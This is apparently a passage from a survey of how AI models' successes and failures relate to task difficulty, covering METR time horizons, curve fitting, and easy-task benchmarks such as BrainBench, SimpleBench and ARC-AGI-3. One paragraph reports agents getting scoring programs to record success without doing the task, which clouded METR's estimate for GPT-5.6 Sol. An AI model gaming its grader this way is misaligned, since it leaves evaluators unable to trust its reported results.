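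Meng and colleagues divided the models at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The earlier models solved 3.8% of the hard problems per attempt, and the later ones solved 27.6%. To test whether this gain was larger than equal improvement at every difficulty level would produce, they estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone. Holding that estimate fixed, they predicted the model's success on hard problems and measured how far the later models exceeded the prediction.

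The later models' log-odds of success on hard problems were about 0.40 higher than predicted, so their odds were about one and a half times as high. This raises the success rate on hard problems from roughly 18% to 25%. The full rise from 3.8% to 27.6% is about 2.3 in log-odds, so most of it is what we would expect from the easier problems. The excess is larger if we predict from easy problems alone (0.72) than from medium problems alone (0.32), although both figures include a small upward bias that the researchers removed from the 0.40.

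The result depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Without them, the estimate before that correction falls from 0.45 to 0.15, and the data are too limited to show that the effect would appear in a new family of models. The result also depends on the assumption that ability matters equally for hard problems and easier ones. If ability mattered about a fifth more for hard problems, the excess would disappear. The researchers estimate that it matters somewhat less, which would make the excess about 0.74, so they present 0.40 as the cautious figure.

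Giving older models more attempts at hard problems helped them only a little. When Meng and colleagues counted a hard problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, the older models' success rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, so most of their failures were not bad luck that a retry would fix. Newer models may still benefit from spending more computation on each problem by thinking for longer within a single attempt. The analysis can't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effects of scaling and of extra computation when the model is used.

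The researchers claim an extra gain on hard problems only for competitive programming. When they measure difficulty by the time people need, a single rising ability reproduces most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks. So there is reasonable evidence for a small extra gain in that one field, on top of a much larger general improvement. Such a gain flattens the success curve, as GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5-turbo did, but it can occur without new failures on easy problems.

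### When the test's designer decides what is hard

Many benchmarks have difficulty levels that nobody has checked against people's results. A careful example is the planning test by Masud and colleagues, which has 1,000 problems in Bangla about life in Bangladesh, such as booking clinic appointments, planning ferry journeys and dividing relief rice. The designers set the levels by counting the binding constraints and supporting facts that a solver needs. They rated a problem with up to 10 of these as easy and one with more than 20 as hard.

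OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna found the right plan for 96.0% of the solvable easy problems but only 69.0% of the solvable hard ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later and stronger model, missed 12 of the 744 solvable problems across all difficulty levels. The test has 400 hard problems and only 256 unsolvable ones, so at least 144 of the hard problems are solvable. Even if all 12 misses were on hard problems, Sol solved more than 91% of the solvable hard ones. Its advantage over Luna is therefore at least 22 points on hard problems and at most 4 on easy ones. Both models used a low reasoning setting, but they differ in version and product line.

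The greater amount of work may explain some of Luna's fall, but probably not all of it. If an easy problem has eight conditions and Luna is equally likely to fail each one, a 96% success rate implies a risk of about 0.5% per condition. At that rate, a problem would need more than 70 conditions to lower the success rate to 69%. More likely, the conditions also interact, so that satisfying one makes another harder to satisfy.

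It isn't clear that people would find the same problems hard. The test's designers say they did not check their difficulty levels against human effort, and a patient person with a pencil might solve a long roster slowly but correctly. The scoring is also strict. One of Sol's failures was a plan that started an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test when the instructions required 45, and three others broke only the rule for choosing between equally good plans. Not every kind of problem in the test gets harder for models at the higher levels. Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning recognised 54% of the easy unsolvable problems and 67% of the hard ones, perhaps because it called nearly half of all the problems unsolvable.

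*LoCoBench* (2025), a test of software engineering with large amounts of code, has four fixed levels and results for several generations of models. The figures are composite scores, not success rates:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.044 | 2.081 | 2.083 | 2.084 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.194 | 2.194 | 2.205 | 2.195 |
| o3 | 2.086 | 2.149 | 2.187 | 2.195 |
| GPT-5 | 2.254 | 2.268 | 2.298 | 2.323 |
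| Change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | +0.210 | +0.187 | +0.215 | +0.239 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.326 | 2.299 | 2.256 | 2.262 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.309 | 2.289 | 2.283 | 2.269 |
| Change from Claude 3.7 to 4 | −0.017 | −0.010 | +0.027 | +0.007 |

The table is poor evidence about easy and hard tasks in the ordinary sense, although some of its results fit the idea that newer models gain more on hard tasks. GPT-5 gained most at the expert level, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than its predecessor on the two harder levels and slightly worse on the two easier ones. But the differences between the levels are tiny, and all four OpenAI models scored higher on expert tasks than on easy ones. Either the labels don't describe what makes these tasks difficult, or the composite score measures something other than success.

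The labels "easy" and "hard" also mean different things on different tests. *OJBench* (2025), which presents a collection of competition programming problems, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 100% of the easy problems and 41.5% of the hard ones on LiveCodeBench. On OJBench, a version of the same model solved 84% of the easy problems and 9% of the hard ones. Comparing an old model's results on one test with a new model's results on the other could therefore make the gains on easy or hard problems look larger or smaller than they are.

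The strongest models now solve nearly all the problems on some tests with fixed difficulty levels. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 99 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, with 33 from each of its three difficulty levels. Twelve of the models solved more than 90% of the problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7%. With so few failures left, such a test can show that a model has improved on hard problems, but it can hardly show whether a future model improves more on hard problems than on easy ones. The researchers also chose problems whose solutions differ greatly in running time, so the problems may not be typical of their levels.

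### When models decide what is hard

*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual coding benchmark, calls a task easy if six models passed it in at least two thirds of their combined attempts, and hard if they passed it in fewer than one third. These labels are useful for comparing models, but they can't be used to find surprising failures, because a task that any person could do and that models nearly always failed would be labelled hard.

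The same problem affects a finding that might otherwise suggest larger models get worse at easy questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on multiple-choice questions, including the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They ranked each question by how well the smaller models did on it. Their score is −(1 − p)², where p is the probability a model gives to the right answer among the options. It runs from −1 to 0 and, unlike a count of right answers, reflects small changes in confidence.

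As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell, and then rose steadily. At first the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. Once scores on the easy questions began to rise again, the overall score climbed sharply, which made it look as if an ability had appeared suddenly.

Three Pythia models, all trained on the same data, show both patterns. They have 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters. A question in the easiest group asked which of four things comes from cacao seeds. In order of size, the models gave "chocolate" probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32%. A question in the hardest group asked whether it was morally wrong to play tic-tac-toe while one's parents slept, or to go down an empty slide. The models gave the right answer, that neither was wrong, probabilities of 48%, 6% and 29%.

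Wu and Lo suggest that the U appears because growing models first learn to solve a simpler problem that resembles the real one. A question in the hardest group asks which way heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics, and small models gave the correct option the lowest probability, as if the word "doesn't" weren't there. They link the inverted U to double descent, a known pattern in which a growing neural network gets worse as it begins to fit the noise in its data, then improves again when it is larger still. This explanation rests on the resemblance between the two patterns, and they didn't test it directly.

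The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may also contribute to the pattern. Some questions count as easy because small models happened to favour the right option, and we would expect other models to do less well on them even if ability had not really declined. The pattern did not appear on ARC and HellaSwag, two other multiple-choice tests. When Wu and Lo counted right answers instead of using their own score, the U on the hardest questions largely disappeared, because accuracy stayed near zero, but the inverted U on the easiest questions remained.

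Their groups also have little to do with what people find hard. Almost anyone could answer the question about tic-tac-toe and the slide, but it was in the hardest group. The easiest group included a question about what percentage of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. On MMLU, scores on easy questions stopped falling once models were trained with about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, far fewer than developers now use to train a leading model. Beyond that point, scores rose on both easy and hard questions.

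## How does success fall with the time a task takes people, and is that changing?

AI models succeed less often at software tasks that take people longer, and newer models can do much longer tasks than older ones. But newer models' success rates don't clearly fall more steeply as tasks get longer, so their successes and failures probably don't track this measure of human difficulty any more closely than older models' did. The same data are weaker evidence about how often models fail at easy tasks, because estimates for very short tasks depend mostly on which curve a researcher fits.

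Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It tests AI agents, which are models with tools that let them work through a task in many steps.

### From working times to time horizons

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and its current set of 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

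METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. According to its page of latest results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two statisticians, reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

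An agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. We can write the curve as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes people and β controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Both horizons refer to the time people take, not the time the agent works, which is usually several times shorter.

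The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, tasks have to be a quarter as long for success to rise from 50% to 80%, and if β is 0.5, they have to be one-sixteenth as long. If success fell from 100% to 0% at a single task length, the two horizons would be equal.

A model's horizon can grow without its curve getting steeper. If h doubles and β stays the same, the curve moves towards longer tasks without changing shape. The model then fails less often at tasks of every length, including the shortest, but its difficulty concordance is unchanged.

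### Is the gap between the horizons closing?

The 50% horizon has grown quickly. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

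METR's 80% horizons appear in several publications. An independent reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, quotes the original figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives a later one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* gives the one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR reports that a correction for noise raised Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by 9% to 1 hour 16 minutes, so it was about 1 hour 10 minutes before.

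| Model | Task set and date of estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original, 2025 | 56 min | About 15 min | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original, 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original, March 2026 | 55 min | 20 min | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Current, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Current, May 2026 | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5.2 |

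In these figures, the ratio was much larger for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would mean the newer models' success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. However, part of this increase probably comes from how METR fits the curve.

A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from about 10 to less than 4.5. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make a model look better on long ones.

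The steepness of each model's curve is also hard to estimate from 228 tasks. METR tested several kinds of curve by leaving out a family of similar tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. The predictions were most accurate when every model had the same steepness. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this works better than a separate steepness for each model. With the shared steepness, Opus 4.6's horizons are about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes, a ratio of 5.2, and this ratio is necessarily the same for every model. The models may still differ in steepness, but METR's data are too noisy to measure by how much.

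Another way to fit the data makes the ratio rise and then fall. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, an unreviewed analysis, used isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. These are some of the results for METR's tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.1 min | 49 s | 3.8 |
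| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.5 min | 1.5 min | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (October 2024) | 45.4 min | 2.4 min | 18.9 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 1.0 h | 6.1 min | 9.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 57.8 min | 21.7 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.8 h | 1.1 h | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 3.7 h | 1.5 h | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6.2 h | 1.7 h | 3.6 |

The high ratios in late 2024 may have more to do with the tasks than with the models. Nguyen and Fithian found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI models than shorter ones. A small improvement can therefore move a model's 50% horizon across most of that range while its 80% horizon is still near the bottom. This fits the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 2.4 minutes and a 50% horizon of 45.4 minutes. Later models' 80% horizons crossed the range too, and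 the ratio fell again.

Gulyas's analysis of 18 models used isotonic regression and found that the 80% horizon doubled every 111 days and the 50% horizon every 130, so the ratio between them shrank. With METR's logistic curve, both doubled every 121 days and the ratio stayed the same. When METR tested how well different methods predicted results on missing task families, isotonic regression was not among the better ones, so the apparent narrowing is weak evidence of rising concordance.

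METR's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the newest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and that the 95% confidence interval for the early Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Even if its 80% horizon were exact, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon could be from about 3 to 18. METR labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. People have been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or longer, and METR relies on estimates for the rest.

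Cheating makes the newest results even harder to interpret. Agents sometimes get the scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended, so METR has human reviewers check suspicious attempts and rescore them if necessary. In June 2026, METR could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of such cheating. The horizon is longer if these attempts count as successes than if they count as failures. Discarding them leaves fewer results for estimating the horizon, which matters most for long tasks because there are so few.

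### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a simpler model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In it, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so the agent completes half of the tasks of that length, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. The 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

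We would expect this pattern if a task consisted of many steps and a single mistake made the whole task fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, which rises to 90% if it gets 99.9% of steps right. Making the horizon ten times as long therefore requires cutting the error rate per step to about a tenth.

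On this model, longer horizons imply fewer failures on easy tasks. If we treat each minute of human work as a step, METR's January figures imply that the failure rate per minute, and therefore on one-minute tasks, fell from about 1.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.2% for Opus 4.5.

Ord's constant failure rate model predicts a ratio of 3.1 between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close to that, but its ratios for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are more than three times as large. Given Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, while METR's estimate is 27 minutes. Gulyas's isotonic fit gives Opus 4.5 a ratio of 2.5, much closer to Ord's prediction, so the size of the disagreement also depends on which curve is fitted to the data.

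A Weibull curve is a more flexible version of Ord's model in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on. Another researcher, Gus Hamilton, fitted this curve to METR's data. METR then tried it too and found that it predicted results about as well as the logistic. A Weibull curve that passes through both of Opus 4.5's horizons has a failure rate that falls steeply as the task goes on.

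This could happen without agents getting more careful as they work, because some tasks may be far harder for an agent than others of the same length. The agent would then fail the hard ones early and mostly succeed at the rest. METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result six times in a row. Many failures must therefore come from something about the particular task rather than a chance slip at some step.

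Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes, which lengthens their METR horizons. Suppose one agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps but corrects 90% of its mistakes, while another makes a mistake on 0.2% of steps and corrects none. Both leave a mistake uncorrected on 0.2% of steps, so they have the same horizon. But on a one-step task with no chance to check the answer, the first agent fails ten times as often. If horizons grew mainly because models got better at correcting mistakes, error rates on easy tasks would have fallen much less than the horizons suggest.

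Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which models received the knowledge and plan they needed for a long task and only had to carry it out. In models that didn't reason first, earlier errors made later ones more likely, so their success would fall faster than pⁿ. When Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoned before acting, its accuracy stayed relatively stable, even at the hundredth turn. But self-correction can also introduce errors, since models asked to reconsider their answers sometimes replace correct ones with wrong ones.

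### How short must a task be for 99% success?

Anyone who wants to delegate easy tasks without checking them needs a success rate much higher than 80%. METR originally estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Applying METR's formula to these estimates gives a β of about 0.58. The 99% horizon is then 289 minutes divided by 99^(1/0.58), which is about 7 seconds. A constant failure rate fitted to the 50% horizon gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, more than 35 times as long.

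These answers differ partly because the second calculation doesn't use the 80% estimate. But even curves with the same two horizons can give different success rates on short tasks. The table includes a Cauchy curve, which METR also tried and which approaches 100% very slowly.

| Curve for Opus 4.5 | Horizons it matches | 99% horizon | Failure rate on one-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50% and 80% | 7 seconds | 3.5% |
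| Weibull | 50% and 80% | 2.5 seconds | 4.5% |
| Cauchy | 50% and 80% | Far below a billionth of a second | 9.4% |
| Constant failure rate | 50% only | 4 minutes | 0.2% |
| Constant failure rate | 80% only | 73 seconds | 0.8% |

These figures come from fitted curves, not from measuring Opus 4.5 on one-minute tasks. The 3.5% failure rate mostly reflects the choice of a logistic curve, and the 0.2% rate that of Ord's model. The Cauchy result is absurd as a horizon, but it shows how little the data at 27 minutes and nearly 5 hours constrain estimates for tasks that take people a few seconds.

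METR also tried a curve capped at a 99.5% success rate, inspired by research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one in 100. If a model failed at just over 1% of even the shortest tasks, as some people do, it would have no 99% horizon.

Even the 80% horizon is uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the 80% horizons of leading models at about a tenth of METR's figures, because the hardest tasks of a given length lower the average success rate. For one model, which a commenter from METR took to be Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes and the reanalysis gave 5 minutes. If every task had the typical difficulty for its length, the reanalysis would give 110 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model, which also accounts for harder tasks, gave figures about twice as high as METR's. He suspected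 that the reanalysis treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

### Success on the shortest tasks

Models have improved on the shortest tasks since GPT-4, though unevenly. In Gulyas's analysis, GPT-4's success rate fell below 80% once tasks took people longer than 49 seconds, while GPT-5.2's stayed above 80% for tasks of up to 1.7 hours. The analysis uses isotonic regression, which follows the observed results closely, so it is better evidence of fewer failures on short tasks than an extrapolated logistic curve. It still can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 10%.

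METR says that models still occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. Its experiment with Opus 4.6 implies that the model failed some tasks shorter than 15 minutes, despite having a 50% horizon of 12 hours. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a commenter recalls that xAI's Grok 4 failed tasks that take people 2 seconds, 2 minutes and 2 hours. The commenter also writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed every task shorter than a minute, but that the slightly newer GPT-5.2 did not. This is one person's reading of the results, but it suggests that a newer model with a longer horizon can fail a short task that an older one passes.

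The short tasks are also too few for a precise error rate. METR wrote 66 of them for the original study, so a single broken scoring program would add 1.5 percentage points to the apparent error rate, more than the 1% that a 99% standard allows. METR gives this sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason for not publishing 99% horizons. To measure them, it would also need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on.

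### Does time capture how hard a task seems?

METR uses the time a task takes people as a measure of its difficulty, but it doesn't count work that someone could easily split into independent pieces as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, remain one-hour tasks. The long tasks in the set should therefore need some sustained thought, as when someone looks for a fault in a complex system and each repair reveals another problem.

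But a task that is short for METR's professionals may be impossible for most people. Most people could look up a fact that takes a software engineer a few minutes to find, but people who can't program would fail even a short programming task. So only some failures on METR's short tasks are failures at things nearly everyone would get right.

Across METR's full range of software tasks, the time a task takes people predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI models, although difficulty changes little between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian therefore argue that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside software, the relationship can be much weaker. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had a low correlation with AI success in understanding videos, and similar results on a broad range of economically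 useful tasks. METR expects horizons for all such work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

People who delegate a task also have to guess how long it would take a person. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of some tasks before anyone attempted them, and METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. If success falls with task length at the rate that best predicts METR's results, a user who expects 80% success but underestimates the task's length by a factor of four will get about 56%.

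## Do the newest models still fail tasks that almost anyone can do?

The newest models still fail some tasks that almost anyone can do, though much less often than models from 2024 did. On almost every test of easy tasks that researchers have given to several generations of models, newer models make far fewer mistakes, and on some tests they now match or beat people. Progress has been less even on tasks that involve images. Most of this evidence is about how often models get easy tasks wrong, but few of the tests' designers measured how many people get them right, so some "easy" tasks may be harder than they look.

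### Old tests without the faulty questions

By early 2025, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Many people blamed faulty questions for the other 5%, and developers moved on to harder tests. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this explanation in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave several leading models questions from fifteen older tests, often using only a random sample of a test's questions. They inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed, corrected wrong official answers, and threw out ambiguous or contradictory questions.

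The researchers found faults in 27 of the 300 questions they took from GSM8K, and these faults explained about half of the models' apparent errors on it. The true rate of faulty questions in GSM8K is probably far lower than the 42% given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report's chart labels the measure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be bad.

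The models still made real mistakes after the cleaning. In one question, someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, failed to say that "it" was the coffee.

Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes. On average across five kinds of text question, Meta's Llama 3.1 missed 4.0% with 70 billion parameters and 1.9% with 405 billion. Both versions belong to the same series, so this is fairly clean evidence that scaling helps. OpenAI's o1 missed 0.75% on its high reasoning setting, down from 2.5% for o1-preview. The newer o3-mini, however, missed 3.2%, slightly more than o1-mini, and over half of its errors came from a single reading test.

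GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all 421 questions right on the three simplest sets of arithmetic problems, which suggests an error rate below about 0.7%. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had found that the models of 2023 were not dependable at any level of difficulty, but newer models may now be dependable at simple arithmetic. However, these tests had been public for years, and the questions may have been in the models' training data. The results also stop at January 2025, so they don't cover the newest models.

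### Famous puzzles made easy

For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each so that the answer became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

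| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |

All ten models compared did better on the hard puzzles than on the easy ones, the opposite of what a user would expect. The difference shrank in newer models, mostly because they got more of the easy versions right. The older models had the most room to improve on the easy puzzles, whereas strong models have usually gained more points on hard tasks.

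The models failed partly because the easy versions resembled the original puzzles. Malek and colleagues used AI models to rewrite 64 of the easy versions in a new setting, with football fans instead of chameleons, for example, and then checked the rewrites themselves. All nine models they tested did better on the rewritten questions. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and o3's from 75% to 80%.

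Even so, o3 missed a fifth of the rewritten questions. The answers ought to be obvious to anyone, but the researchers didn't test the questions on people, so they may not be. For example, someone reading the chameleon question for the first time may need more than a moment to see that two equal groups can pair off.

The scores may also overstate the models' ability, because they count only the final answer. o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all turn maroon, but it never identified the pairing. It recalled the proof that rules this out in the original puzzle, found that the proof no longer applied, and concluded the answer must be yes.

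The same researchers gave models simple but tedious tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a passage. With five attempts at each passage, GPT-4o counted correctly for only 15% of the passages, while o1 did so for all of them. When o1 had to count three or more different words in much longer passages, its accuracy fell below 40%. Many people would lose count too, so this result is weaker evidence of failure at an easy task.

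### Trick questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions that an average adult should be able to answer within seconds. One is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the agency needs the car back.

Tang gave the questions to eight models. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 39.7% right and its newer GPT-5.4 got 70.7%, so the error rate roughly halved. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.3% when it reasoned at length before answering. On the five questions like the one about the rental car, GPT-4o was always wrong, and Opus 4.6 was right 73% of the time without the extra reasoning. The extra reasoning raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by only about 3 points each, and it made each of them worse on some kinds of question.

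Tang includes no human baseline, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors are failures at easy tasks. Some of the questions may be hard for people. One group is about exponential growth, which people often underestimate, and another is about common mistaken beliefs in physics. The models averaged 95% on the exponential growth questions, their best result in any group.

Some of the official answers are also open to argument. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away when your boat needs repairs. Tang's answer is to sail, but a boat in need of repair might not be able to. All eight models failed three of the questions at every attempt. Under Vendrow and colleagues' method, a person would have inspected those three questions, because a unanimous failure can mean that the official answer is wrong.

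The category scores are imprecise as well. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, but the totals are out of 300, which implies three times. If so, each category score would be based on 15 answers, since each category has five questions.

SimpleBench, another test of this kind, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. It does have a human baseline, though a small one. Nine people averaged 83.7%, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. An earlier version of the SimpleBench page listed o1-preview at 41.7% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%, and a later version listed Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%. According to the website Tabbit's summary of the September 2026 rankings, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 (86.6%) and GPT-6 Astra Pro (86.5%), scored above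 the human average.

A lead of 3 points doesn't establish that these models have overtaken people. The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, or about 225 answers, so it has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, even before we allow for differences between those people. People also missed about one question in six. A model that misses 13% may be failing on the same questions that people get wrong, or on different ones that nearly everyone gets right, and we can't tell which from the overall score.

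### The ARC-AGI tests

Models have improved fastest on the ARC-AGI tests, in which the non-profit ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that o3 scored 3.0% in April 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, while the average person scored 60%. A later post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, reports that AI has since overtaken people.

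ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a model that finishes a game with many wasted actions scores lower.

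The best score at launch was 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's paper on the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and ARC Prize uses this one to compare models from different companies on equal terms. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

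Both results come from the same model, so the higher figure isn't a later improvement. It suggests that most of Astra's failures on the Standard harness happened because it lost track of what it had worked out, not because it couldn't work it out. The second harness is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people playing a game remember what they were thinking a minute ago. With that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

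Test conditions may also have held back earlier models. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI argues that the way ARC Prize ran the test lowered its models' results. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion. Even if tripled, the early scores would have been below 2%. ARC Prize also changed the scoring, as it explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It had compared models with the second-best human player on each level, and it moved to a baseline closer to typical play. Scores before and after the change may not be strictly comparable, though an easier baseline can hardly account for a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

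Before Astra's release, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, along with the models' written reasoning, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The analysis identified three systematic kinds of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In the most common kind, the models noticed details correctly but didn't understand the game as a whole. They also sometimes rejected a correct hypothesis or got stuck on a wrong one.

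ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but this doesn't mean that any one person can. For ARC-AGI-2, the equivalent claim meant that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each puzzle had solved at least part of it. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. It set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. The early model scores of under 1% were far below what ordinary people could do, but they don't show that models failed at games nearly everyone could finish.

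### Pictures, clocks and chores

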